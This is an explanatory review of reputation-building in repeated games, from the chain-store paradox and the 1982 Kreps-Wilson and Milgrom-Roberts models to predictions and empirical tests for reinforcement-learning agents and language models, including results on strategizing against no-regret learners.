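# Reputation-building by reinforcement-learning agents and language models in repeated games

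## What a reputation is in game theory, and what would show that an agent is building one

In game theory, a player's reputation is what other players believe about its hidden motives, based on its past actions. Reputations matter in repeated games, where players interact many times in the same basic way and can observe earlier play. A firm that starts a costly price war against every new competitor may like fighting, or it may be an ordinary profit-seeking firm that takes a loss today to deter the next competitor. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when such a loss is worth taking. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial agents, including programs that learn from numerical rewards (reinforcement learning) and large language models.

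A player's type is its private characteristics, such as its payoffs or its honesty, which others cannot see directly. A game has incomplete information when at least one player does not know another's type. A commitment type always follows one fixed rule, such as always fighting or always telling the truth, regardless of the consequences. A player's reputation is the probability that others assign, given past play, to its being a particular type. In feigned commitment, an ordinary player acts as a commitment type would, accepting a lower payoff now because it gains if others believe it is one.

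### The chain-store game

The standard example comes from Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). An incumbent firm has branches in several towns and faces one potential rival in each, one after another. Each rival either stays out or enters. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it, which hurts both. Suppose there are ten rivals, and each sees everything that happened before its turn. The incumbent earns 2 if a rival stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −1 if it fights. A rival earns 0 if it stays out, 0.5 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and −0.5 if it enters and the incumbent fights.

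Reasoning backward from the last rival shows that the incumbent cannot deter later rivals by fighting the first one or two, although common sense suggests it could. If the tenth rival enters, the incumbent has no one left to deter and will accommodate, since 0 beats −1. The tenth rival knows this and enters whatever has happened before. Fighting the ninth rival therefore cannot influence the tenth, so the incumbent accommodates the ninth as well, and the ninth enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival. All ten enter, the incumbent accommodates every one, and it earns 0 instead of the 20 it would have earned by deterring them all.

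This reasoning conflicts with how people would plausibly play. Selten called the conflict the "chain store paradox" and thought that explaining human behaviour would need some account of limited rationality.

### How a little doubt restores deterrence

Two papers published together in 1982 offered a different solution, in which every player is rational. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) kept Selten's game but added a small chance that the incumbent prefers fighting to accommodating. In the paper's equilibrium, this "tough" incumbent fights every entry, so it behaves as a commitment type. For example, the rivals might start out believing there is a 10% chance that the incumbent is tough.

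The rivals revise that belief by Bayes' rule. If p is the reputation before an entry and f is the chance that an ordinary incumbent would fight it, the reputation after a fight is p / (p + (1 − p) × f). A fight is strong evidence of toughness when f is small, but the rivals learn nothing from it when f is 1, because either type would have fought. If the incumbent accommodates, its reputation falls to zero, since a tough incumbent never accommodates, and Selten's argument then applies to the rest of the game.

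When n rivals have yet to decide, the next one stays out for certain if the incumbent's reputation is above 0.5^n and enters if it is below. We find these thresholds by working backwards from the last rival. A rival breaks even by entering when the chance of a fight is one half. Only a tough incumbent fights the last rival, so the last threshold is 0.5. With two rivals left, an ordinary incumbent whose reputation p is below 0.5 cannot always fight, because fighting would then leave its reputation unchanged and the last rival would enter anyway. It also cannot always give in, because a single fight would then prove toughness, and the benefit of that would more than make up for the loss from fighting. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight is then p / 0.5, which equals one half when p is 0.25, so the threshold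 is 0.25. Each further step back halves the threshold again.

The table shows the game starting from a reputation of 0.10, on the path where the incumbent has fought every entry and the ninth rival has entered.

| Rival | Rivals left | Threshold | Reputation on arrival | Rival's choice | Ordinary incumbent's reply to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 6th | 10 to 5 | 0.001 to 0.031 | 0.10 | Stays out | Fights for certain |
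| 7th | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.10 | Stays out | Fights with probability 7/9 |
| 8th | 3 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Enters | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| 9th | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Stays out half the time | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| 10th | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Stays out half the time | Accommodates |

The first seven rivals stay out. The eighth enters because the chance of a fight is only 40%, which is the 10% chance that the incumbent is tough plus a third of the 90% chance that it is ordinary. If the incumbent fights, its reputation rises from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. The ninth rival is then indifferent and stays out half the time. An ordinary incumbent is willing to randomise because fighting loses it 1 but gives it an even chance of gaining 2, so the loss equals the expected gain.

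Game theorists call the early play pooling, because both types would act the same way and rivals learn nothing about the incumbent's type. Play against the eighth rival is semi-separating, because one type randomises and a fight only partly reveals the incumbent's type.

An ordinary incumbent expects to earn 14 in this game, all from seven rivals who stay out. If the first of them entered by mistake, the incumbent would lose 1 by fighting but preserve expected future earnings of 12. A reputation can therefore deter entry without any fights, so counting only fights would miss it. A 10% prior chance of toughness is also more than deterrence requires. Kreps and Wilson point out that, with these payoffs, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten remain.

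The companion paper, Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), reached much the same result from different assumptions. In their model, fighting always costs the incumbent money in the market where it happens, and rivals are unsure whether the incumbent is choosing its actions or following a simple rule such as "always fight". Suppose every rival has an outside opportunity worth at least three quarters of what unopposed entry would bring. If rivals believe there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent follows the "always fight" rule, an incumbent that fights every time will face at most four entries, however many markets it has. If they believe the chance is one in a billion, the limit is fourteen.

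Milgrom and Roberts trace Selten's result to the assumption that accommodation is commonly known to be the incumbent's best reply, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Under that assumption, the next rival would expect accommodation even after a long, unbroken record of fights.

### Patience, cooperation and the choice of type

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gave the general version for one long-lived player. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by publicly committing to a strategy before the other player responds. In the chain-store example this is 2 a round, since no one would enter against an incumbent committed to fighting. If others give any positive probability to the player being a type that always plays the strategy that earns this value,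 a sufficiently patient player earns at least close to the Stackelberg value in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). The result needs some modification in games where players move in turn, because an incumbent that never faces entry cannot show how it would respond.

An agent that sometimes departs from its commitment action may still be benefiting from a reputation, because high earnings do not require perfect consistency. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2021) studied how often a patient player must play the commitment action against a succession of short-lived opponents. In the class of games they cover, the player does so every time in some equilibria, but in others it does so noticeably less often, however patient it is.

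The same logic can produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in a single round by defecting, although both would be better off cooperating. If the last round is known, backward induction again rules out cooperation from the start. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, added a small chance that one player can only play Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. An ordinary player then gains by imitating a Tit-for-Tat player until near the end. The maximum number of rounds in which either player defects depends on the payoffs and on the initial probability of a Tit-for-Tat player, but not on the length of the game.

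The predicted behaviour depends heavily on which type the players have in mind. Kreps and colleagues also show that if one player's payoffs within a single round are in doubt and the other's are known, both players still defect in every round. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a clever choice of the initial doubt could make the analysis predict almost any behaviour, and they add that game theory does not help with the choice. This is a serious weakness for anyone studying real or artificial players, because whatever an agent does, somebody can probably find a type that it might be imitating. A convincing test therefore has to fix the candidate type beforehand or, better, control how common it is.

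The game also changes when both sides can build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson let a single rival return again and again, with a chance that it too is tough and gains from entry even if it is fought. The result is a game of chicken. Each ordinary player keeps fighting at a loss because the first to yield loses the rest of the game, though at any moment there is a small chance that it gives in. Artificial agents trained against copies of themselves, a method called self-play, could end up in a position closer to this one than to Selten's.

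### Five signs of reputation-building

The models suggest five things to look for. None is decisive alone, and a few are easy to misread.

To count as reputation-building, an act must lower the agent's immediate payoff. Whether it does depends on the agent's own preferences. The tough incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's model gains immediately by fighting, so its fighting does not meet this condition. Researchers can check the condition for a reinforcement learner because they wrote its reward. A language model may have picked up preferences in training that the payoffs in a prompt do not capture, which makes it much harder to tell what the model gives up by acting.

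The behaviour should also depend on others' uncertainty about the agent's type. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds to the 1982 models a public signal about the incumbent's type at the end of each period. As the signals come closer to fully revealing the type, the game approaches Selten's, in which nothing deters entry. An experimenter can test this by telling rivals the incumbent's type and seeing whether the incumbent stops fighting entry.

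A game with no known end is a poor setting for that test, because deterrence may rest on an ordinary threat of lost future profit instead of doubt about the incumbent's type. Milgrom and Roberts show that if rivals keep coming forever and the incumbent is patient enough, "stay out unless the incumbent has ever accommodated" can be an equilibrium even when rivals are certain of the incumbent's type. It can also be an equilibrium for every rival to enter and the incumbent to accommodate each time.

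Experiments with people face a related difficulty, because participants may bring beliefs and motives that the experimenters did not give them. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had a monopolist face a series of different entrants over eight periods. Monopolists who lost money by fighting still often fought early entrants, even when the experimenters had put no tough monopolists into the game. Participants may have arrived with their own suspicions about one another, which would be consistent with the theory, or they may have fought for some other reason. The data did contradict several of the theory's predictions. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the mechanism more directly by varying both whether people could build a reputation and what they believed about their opponents. The responses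 strongly supported the reputation account, but the results also pointed to what Andreoni and Miller call "homemade altruism", a readiness to cooperate that people bring with them. Language models, unlike agents trained from scratch, probably also bring such dispositions, because they have learned from human writing.

An agent that gives up immediate reward to build a reputation should do so less as the end nears or as it values future rewards less. In the worked example, an ordinary incumbent would certainly fight any of the first six rivals and would never fight the last. The discount factor is the weight an agent gives to the next round's reward relative to this round's. If it is below 1/3, an ordinary incumbent accommodates the first entrant, because even an endless run of 2s starting next round would be worth less than the 1 it loses by fighting. If it is above 1/2, the equilibrium keeps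 its original shape.

A decline in fighting over time is weak evidence of reputation-building if the agent is still learning, since it may only be finding out that fighting lowers its payoff. For the prisoner's dilemma, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe half a century of experiments as inconclusive on whether cooperation falls with experience. Changing the length of the game helps to separate learning from reputation-building. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the incumbent's rule for when to fight depends on how many markets remain, not how many have passed. If the game doubles from ten rivals to twenty, the late drop in fighting should therefore shift toward the end of the longer game.

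Later rivals must also be able to see what happened to earlier ones. Otherwise, the agent loses 1 by fighting and gains nothing. According to Milgrom and Roberts, reputation-building needs both a chance to observe past behaviour and uncertainty about options or motives. When the rivals are different players, researchers can easily test for reputation-building by hiding the record from some of them and comparing how the agent behaves. The test is harder to run with a single partner who returns every round, because that partner saw the earlier rounds.

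Finally, the act must benefit the agent because of how others respond to it, so the researcher must also look at the other players. If rivals enter regardless, fighting only reduces the incumbent's profit, and an incumbent that wants profit should stop. Li and Pei derive a prediction of this kind for the entry game: a small subsidy to rivals for entering makes a reputation-building incumbent fight more, while a large one removes its reason to fight. A more direct method is the forced-deviation test, in which the researcher makes one trained agent depart from its usual play and measures how the other responds and who gains. The test is especially useful when deterrence is complete, because no rival then enters on its own and the incumbent's response to entry would go unobserved. The test shows what a deviation leads to, but the agent may have acted as it did for other reasons.

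### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose an agent fights early entrants at a loss and rivals then stay away. The agent may have a fixed habit of fighting, it may have learned from the results of earlier play that fighting early tends to raise its later payoffs, or it may reason about what rivals believe and fight to change those beliefs. The question about artificial agents is which of these explanations the evidence supports.

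A habit can be very profitable. The "always fight" rule in Milgrom and Roberts's model is just a habit, yet it deters rivals as well as any calculation would. An agent with such a habit is a commitment type, not an agent pretending to be one. The sign of such an agent is that it fights regardless of circumstances, even against the last rival and when nobody is watching.

To learn a response, an agent needs only a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and rewards that adjust that policy. Model-free reinforcement learning works this way, without a model of the environment or other players. Whether agents without beliefs can learn to build reputations like this is a separate theoretical question. Milgrom and Roberts remark that an incumbent would fight if it merely expected rivals to assume that past behaviour will continue. The incumbent would need an expectation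 about what rivals do, but not about what they think of its type.

Reasoning about beliefs requires more. The usual evidence for it is explicit belief modelling, meaning a component, an input or a stated step that represents what another player believes. An example by Milgrom and Roberts shows how intricate such beliefs can become and how little of them behaviour may reveal. An ordinary incumbent faces two rivals. The first knows that the incumbent is ordinary. The incumbent thinks it equally likely that the second knows this too or that it still suspects an automatic fighter. Fighting the first rival costs 0.2. The fight keeps the second rival out if that rival is unsure, which is worth 1, but not if it knows the incumbent is ordinary. Fighting therefore returns 0.3 on average, against 0 for accommodating, so the incumbent would fight. The first rival therefore stays out, even though it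 knows that a fight would lose the incumbent money in that market.

An incumbent would behave the same way whether it reached that decision by thinking about what the second rival knows or by playing many such games and finding that fighting brings in 0.3 on average.

Passing all five tests would therefore be strong evidence that the agent is not acting from habit, but much weaker evidence about whether it reasons about rivals' beliefs or has only learned from consequences. An agent that has trained with short and long games, and with visible and hidden records, can learn a suitable response to each. A better test is to change what rivals believe in a way the agent has never met before, such as by announcing that the next rival has seen the incumbent's accounts. An agent that reasons about beliefs should adjust at once, whereas one that has only learned from consequences may need to lose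 some money first. Even this result would be uncertain evidence, because a policy with broad enough training may respond correctly to a new case that resembles earlier ones. If the agent has a separate component for beliefs, removing it and checking whether the costly behaviour stops would give stronger evidence. With language models, a belief that the model writes down about its opponent may also have no influence on the move it then makes.

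## What theory predicts for agents that learn from reward and hold no beliefs

An agent can profit from a reputation without representing what anyone thinks of it, as long as other players respond to its past actions. If they respond by a stable rule, the agent faces an ordinary planning problem in which some actions reduce its reward now and change what others do later. Reinforcement learning can solve many problems of this kind. The predictions are less clear when the other players are also learning, because their responses change while the agent is learning to exploit them.

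### Why a record of past play is enough

Economists who model competition between firms routinely use this simplification. As Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a firm faces a single-agent problem if we take its rivals' strategies as given. It weighs each action's immediate profit against the value of the situation the action leads to.

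*Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) applied the idea to reputation. In its model, one long-lived player meets a succession of short-lived players, each of whom plays once. The long-lived player is either an ordinary type or one of several commitment types. It moves first in each round, and its action produces a public signal that may be noisy. The short-lived player responds after seeing this signal and all earlier ones. The long-lived player also sees every public signal, so it always knows at least as much about the record as the short-lived players do.

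The first result is for games of fixed length. Given any rule by which the short-lived players respond to the signals, for every strategy the long-lived player might use, there is another that does at least as well and depends only on the public signals so far. The long-lived player gains nothing by also using its private memories, because the short-lived players cannot react to what they have not seen. The result holds even if the short-lived players do not follow Bayes' rule and, for example, overreact to recent news, so the long-lived player does not need a theory of how they think.

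The second result adds the assumption that the audience follows Bayes' rule. The long-lived player then needs only the date and the audience's current belief about its type, because that belief summarises the record. This turns the game into a controlled Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The state is the audience's belief, which Bayes' rule updates after the player acts. A player that works from the full record gives up no profit, but it has many more states to learn about.

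The second result, unlike the first, also requires that short-lived players are never indifferent between two actions, or that they break ties in the long-lived player's favour. In the chain-store example, the ninth and tenth rivals are indifferent and stay out only half the time, so the result does not strictly cover the end of that game.

Dalkıran and Yüksel illustrate reputation-building with a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer, who cannot see the effort, chooses an expensive or a cheap product. High effort always lowers the firm's payoff by 1. A customer buys the expensive product only if she thinks high effort is at least 50% likely. If she buys the cheap one and the firm turns out to have chosen high effort, Bayes' rule at least doubles the firm's reputation for being committed to high effort. A firm that starts with a reputation of one in a thousand therefore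 needs at most nine such rounds to pass one half, after which customers buy the expensive product. A firm that knew nothing about Bayes' rule could find the same reputation-building policy by counting its consecutive rounds of high effort and tracking sales.

### A Q-learner with the chain-store payoffs

Q-learning is a model-free method that keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each state. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + δ × max Q(s′, a′). Here δ is the discount factor and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state.

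Suppose an incumbent has the chain-store payoffs of 2 if a rival stays out, 0 if the incumbent accommodates an entrant and −1 if it fights. Each rival enters with 20% probability until the incumbent first accommodates one, after which every later rival enters. The game has no known end, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Once the incumbent has accommodated, it cannot keep anyone out, so its best plan is to accommodate forever and earn 0. If it keeps a clean record by fighting every entrant, it earns 2 in 80% of rounds and −1 in the other 20%, an average of 1.4. A clean record is therefore worth 1.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 14 at the start of a round. When a rival enters, fighting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 14 = 11.6, against 0 for accommodating. If the Q-learner tries both actions often enough in each state, its estimates approach these two values and it learns to fight.

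Fighting is worthwhile when −1 + δ × 1.4 / (1 − δ) is above zero, which requires a discount factor δ above about 0.42. If rivals never tested a clean record, the threshold would be 1/3. Keeping a reputation takes more fights when rivals test more often, and if they test at least two thirds of the time, fighting is not worthwhile at any discount factor below 1.

This agent gives up immediate reward, stops doing so if it discounts future reward too heavily, and gains only because rivals react to its record. Yet its table has no entry for what rivals believe. It would learn the same behaviour whether the rivals were Bayesians who suspected that the incumbent was tough or simple programs that checked whether it had accommodated before.

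Learning can start from a poor policy. Suppose the incumbent currently gives in to the first entrant. A clean record is still worth about 5.7 to it, because most rivals stay away in the meantime. If it fights once and then returns to its old habit, it can expect −1 + 0.9 × 5.7, or about 4.1, so trying a fight teaches it to fight more.

The main obstacle is that a single accommodation permanently spoils the agent's record. An agent that learns during one long game may accommodate once while exploring and never get another chance to learn how much reward a clean record brings. Training over many separate games avoids this problem.

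If the game has a known end, the agent's state must also include the number of rounds left. Against the same rivals in a ten-round game without discounting, the best policy is to fight entry in every round except the last. Fighting in the ninth round lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but preserves a clean record worth 1.6 in the tenth. A Q-learner can therefore reproduce the late drop in fighting that reputation theory predicts, but it has no reason to randomise because each state has a single best action. The randomising in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium arises because rivals adjust to how often the incumbent fights.

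### If the rivals are learning too

The 20% rule was an assumption, and rivals that learn from their own profits would instead enter more often against an incumbent that gives in and less often against one that fights. Each side would then learn from data produced by the other's changing behaviour. Dalkıran and Yüksel warn that, in games generally, simplifying one player's strategy can destroy an equilibrium even if that player loses nothing by it. The reduction to a control problem therefore does not by itself show what happens when both sides adapt.

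*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, 2012) describes an outcome that learning from reward could settle into, called an experience-based equilibrium. Each player assigns a value to each action, given the information it has, and chooses the action with the highest value. In situations that keep recurring, these values must match the average discounted profits that the actions bring. Players need accurate estimates of what follows from their own choices, but they don't need beliefs about anyone's private information.

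Fershtman and Pakes compute such an equilibrium by reinforcement learning. Their algorithm simulates play, adjusts each action's value based on the result, lets the players choose again using the new values, and repeats this until the values agree with simulated experience. This also saves a great deal of computation, because the simulation can concentrate on the states that play reaches. Aguirregabiria and colleagues give the example of a standard industry model with ten firms and 20 quality levels, which has more than 10 trillion states.

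Milgrom and Roberts's two equilibria for the endless game, one with full deterrence and one with constant entry, both appear to fit this definition. With constant entry, the incumbent is right to expect no gain from fighting, because these rivals would enter anyway. With full deterrence, no rival enters, so the incumbent's estimate of the value of fighting could be badly wrong and never be corrected. Occasional test entries would supply the missing evidence. Experience-based equilibrium therefore allows a reputation without beliefs but does not predict that one will form.

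### Playing against a no-regret learner

Theory gives a firmer answer when the rivals are no-regret learners, whose long-run average reward is at least that of the best fixed action in hindsight. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a strategic player, the "optimizer", can earn against such a learner.

Let V be the optimizer's Stackelberg value when it can commit to a randomised strategy. Deng and colleagues prove that, for any ε above zero, the optimizer can earn at least (V − ε)T − o(T) over T rounds, where o(T) is a loss that becomes negligible relative to T as the game gets longer. They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of its other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer might play.

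To prove this, let α be the optimizer's best commitment and b the learner's best response to it. Playing α in every round might fail, because the learner could be indifferent between b and another action. Since b is not weakly dominated, there is a strategy α′ against which b beats every alternative by at least some κ > 0. The optimizer therefore plays α most of the time and α′ with a small probability λ, so the learner loses at least λκ on average whenever it chooses anything but b. A no-regret learner will do that in only a vanishing share of rounds, so the optimizer earns almost V, and it gets closer by making λ smaller.

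In the chain-store game the incumbent can fight every entrant. Each entry then earns the rival 0.5 less than staying out, so a rival whose total regret is at most R can enter at most 2R times. Multiplicative weights is a common no-regret rule that shifts probability towards actions with better past payoffs. A rival using it can keep its expected regret over 10,000 rounds below about 59 if it also learns what the incumbent would have done in rounds when it stayed out. It would then enter fewer than 120 times on average, and the incumbent would earn about 1.96 a round out of a possible 2.

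Levine and Fudenberg derive a similar payoff for a patient player whose opponents suspect that it might be a commitment type. The learner here has no such suspicion and stays out because entry has led to low rewards. A series of rivals that all applied this rule to a shared record would stay out for the same reason.

The optimizer in the proof, however, plays the same strategy in every round. Deng and colleagues show that this fixed strategy works against a learner, but not that an incumbent trained on reward would learn to play it. Such an incumbent would have to keep fighting until rivals learned not to enter, and it might learn to accommodate them before then.

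The optimizer can sometimes do better than V by building a record and then exploiting it. Deng and colleagues construct a game in which the learner chooses between Left, Mid and Right. The learner is "mean-based": it almost always picks the action with the best total payoff so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left, which earns it slightly more than 0. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left now loses the learner 1 a round, so its small lead soon disappears. The learner's best reply to Bottom is Mid, but Mid would have lost 1 a round throughout the first half, and its total takes nearly all of the second half to recover. Until then the learner plays Right, which gives the optimizer 2 a round. The optimizer averages about 1 a round over the whole game, although its Stackelberg value is 0.

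Such gains are impossible if the learner has only two actions, if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner meets a stricter standard called no-swap-regret. To meet this standard, the learner must do about as well in the rounds where it played a given action as it would have done by playing any other single action in all of those rounds, and this must hold for every action. A learner that meets it would not keep playing Right against Bottom.

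### How hard it is to find the best deception

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) define the "deception bonus" as the extra profit a player earns from such tactics, compared with the best fixed strategy the player could announce in advance. The opponents they study respond only to how often the player has taken each action. In many of the results, the opponent picks whatever action would have done best against all of the player's past actions.

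One of their examples shows why an agent must look beyond immediate reward. The player has two actions, one that always yields 0 and one that yields either 1 or a large amount B, depending on what the opponent does. If the player uses the second action every time, the opponent settles on the reply that gives the player 1. If the player alternates between the two actions, it earns B every other round. A player that maximises each round's payoff never takes the first action, so it never discovers that alternating earns more.

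The deception bonus can be arbitrarily large, but it is zero in some games, for instance when one of the opponent's actions is best whatever the player does. Ahmadi and colleagues drew payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and ran 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was consistently low in general-sum games, where the players' interests may partly coincide, and substantially larger in zero-sum games. They suggest this is because general-sum games often contain actions that benefit both sides. The result suggests that announced commitment often gives the player most of the available gain, though random payoffs are a poor guide to games that economists designed to make reputation valuable.

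Finding the best deceptive sequence is easy in small games. Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method that checks every combination of action counts. For a player with two actions, the number of combinations grows only with the square of the game's length. With many actions, the problem can become intractable. They prove that it is NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the best payoff against their simple opponent, even in zero-sum games.

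Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove a related result for a broad class of mean-based learners in general-sum games. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the payoff from the best sequence of actions. This holds even if the algorithm knows the learner's exact rule and may randomise, while being compared only with a deterministic sequence. Zero-sum games are easy by comparison if the learner has a no-regret guarantee, because the optimizer can play its best reply to the learner's current strategy in each round. The opponent in Ahmadi and colleagues' hardness result has no such guarantee.

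These are worst-case results about the best possible deception. In the hard games that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct, the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, whereas the chain-store incumbent has only two actions. An agent can also profit from a reputation without finding the best deception. A Stackelberg strategy can be computed efficiently, and Deng and colleagues' theorem shows that the agent can then secure nearly its full value. We should therefore expect trained agents to miss some profitable deceptions in large games, but these results give no reason to expect that they won't build reputations at all.

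An agent can also partly make up for not knowing its opponent by learning from reward. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a player that has a list of rules its opponent might be using, each based on a limited number of recent rounds. The player computes a good deceptive sequence for each rule, tries them, and increasingly repeats those that earn more. It earns at least half of the best possible payoff, minus a term that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The method requires a neutral action that clears the opponent's memory. It also requires the list of candidate rules, which an agent trained from scratch would not have.

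### Whether two learners reach the equilibrium

In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) let both players learn in a signalling game, where a Sender with a private type sends a signal and a Receiver sees it and chooses an action. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, which reveals the type. The other two kinds of equilibrium, pooling and semi-separating, correspond to early and late play in the chain-store game, respectively.

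The study compared four learning methods. Projected gradient ascent and online mirror ascent both shift probability towards choices with higher expected payoffs. Optimistic mirror ascent adds a step that uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, learns from sampled plays of the game.

Only PPO learned from reward alone. For the other three methods, the researchers' software calculated the Receiver's exact Bayesian belief from the Sender's current strategy and used it to compute the expected payoff of each action. The PPO agents sampled 512 plays in each round of training and adjusted their choices to the payoffs they received, without any belief about the Sender's type.

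The table shows how many of 50 runs from random starting strategies ended very close to an equilibrium.

| Pure or mixed equilibria in the game | Projected gradient ascent | Online mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pooling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| One semi-separating | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

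The semi-separating game is a one-round version of Kreps and Wilson's. The Sender has a 0.6 probability of being ordinary and a 0.4 probability of being a type that always preys on the Receiver. In equilibrium, an ordinary Sender preys two thirds of the time, and a Receiver that sees predation stays in the market two thirds of the time. An ordinary Sender earns 2 by accommodating. If it preys, it earns 1 when the Receiver stays and 4 when the Receiver leaves, which also averages 2.

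Simple learners might circle around this point. If ordinary Senders prey too often, the Receiver does better by staying. Preying then no longer benefits ordinary Senders, so they do it less. This makes preying a better sign of a committed Sender, so the Receiver starts to leave, and ordinary Senders benefit from preying again. Sahitaj and colleagues report that most runs of the three unsuccessful methods kept moving until the end. Two of those methods had exact beliefs, so a lack of correct beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. Its forecasting step distinguished the successful method from the other three.

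A theorem in the same work explains part of the pattern. If the Sender uses every signal in equilibrium, the payoffs nearby push play back towards that equilibrium if and only if it is strict, meaning that any player who deviates does worse. A semi-separating equilibrium is never strict, because a player that randomises must be indifferent between the options it randomises over. The theorem guarantees convergence only for some methods and only from nearby starting points. The success of projected gradient ascent and PPO is an experimental finding.

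With four types, signals and actions instead of two, optimistic mirror ascent was again the only method to reach the semi-separating equilibrium. From nearby starting points, it needed a median of almost 10,000 steps, compared with about 40 in the two-type game. From random starting points, 18% of its runs never reached the equilibrium.

These results suggest how simple learners would behave in the ten-rival chain-store game, although Sahitaj and colleagues did not test this. In the early rounds, the incumbent strictly prefers to fight and rivals strictly prefer to stay out, so simple learners could plausibly settle on those choices. Near the end, the incumbent and its rivals must randomise in exact proportions, and simple learners would probably keep cycling. A researcher who examined an agent at one moment in training might therefore find that it always fights the eighth rival or never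 does, and neither finding would be good evidence against reputation-building.

Early deterrence could survive this instability. An ordinary incumbent expects to earn nothing from the eighth rival onward, so it would fight the sixth to keep out the seventh. The seventh stays out if an ordinary incumbent would fight it with a probability above 4/9, and in equilibrium that probability is 7/9. But while the seventh stays out, the incumbent gets no feedback on how it would respond to entry, so its probability of fighting could drift below 4/9 during training. Deterrence would then end a round earlier.

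### When reputation fails even in theory

The classic results assume a patient player whose audience can learn from the player's record and does not plan ahead. Reputation can fail if the record is too noisy, or if the audience learns too slowly or is also patient.

Noise limits how long a reputation can last. As Dalkıran and Yüksel recount, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed that with imperfect public signals, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if the player's type were known. Under Levine and Fudenberg's approach, a patient player still gets a high average payoff when the record is noisy. A trained agent's reputation could therefore be valuable for a long time and still eventually disappear.

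An audience that learns slowly can eliminate the benefit of building a reputation. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studies buyers who see every earlier buyer's choice but only a limited number of the seller's past actions. However patient the seller is, in some equilibria it earns no more than in the worst equilibrium of a single round. Pei's motivating examples are markets in developing countries, such as those for malaria drugs and milk powder, where buyers continue to expect low quality.

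In Pei's example, buyers start out distrustful. If the seller supplies high quality, the next buyer trusts it with some small probability, and once one buyer has done so, trust continues. A more patient seller will accept a smaller chance of winning trust. As a rough calculation, suppose high quality costs a distrusted seller 1 and trust is worth 2 a round from then on. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 is willing to supply high quality if the chance of winning trust is 1 in 18, while at 0.99 a chance of 1 in 198 is enough. Trust can therefore build more slowly when the seller is more patient, which cancels out the advantage of patience.

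Showing each buyer a few more of the seller's past actions does not rule out these bad equilibria. If the seller has only two actions, a signal about its current action that can appear only when quality is high does rule them out. For example, an inspector could put unforgeable certificates on a small share of high-quality products. Warnings about low-quality products alone would not be enough.

Reputation can still form when memories are short. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023), buyers see only how often the seller took each action in the last K rounds, and they do not know how long the game has lasted. A patient seller can secure approximately its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if K is 1. The result requires that effort lowers the seller's payoff, that buyers' trust raises it, and that effort lowers it less when buyers trust the seller. Buyers must also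 have more reason to trust the seller when its effort is high.

The proof rules out a cycle in which the seller repeatedly exploits its reputation and then rebuilds it. To rebuild it, the seller would have to make an effort while buyers have little trust, which is when effort lowers its payoff the most. A seller willing to do that would have been even more willing to keep up its effort while buyers trusted it. An ordinary seller therefore abandons a clean record at most once in the game. A buyer who sees a clean record can be almost certain that the seller will make an effort this time too, so she trusts it.

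Longer memories can hurt buyers. Suppose the seller shirks once every K rounds. A buyer who sees that it shirked once in the last K rounds knows that it is not committed to high effort, but she puts the chance that it will shirk this round at only about 1/K. If K is large, she still trusts the seller, so the seller can keep shirking occasionally.

One difference between the two models is that buyers in the first can see one another's choices, which helps sustain a norm of distrust. In another model that Pei describes, a bad equilibrium exists even if each buyer sees only one earlier buyer's choice along with the seller's recent actions. Researchers who train artificial agents should therefore consider both what the agents can observe and how far back they can see.

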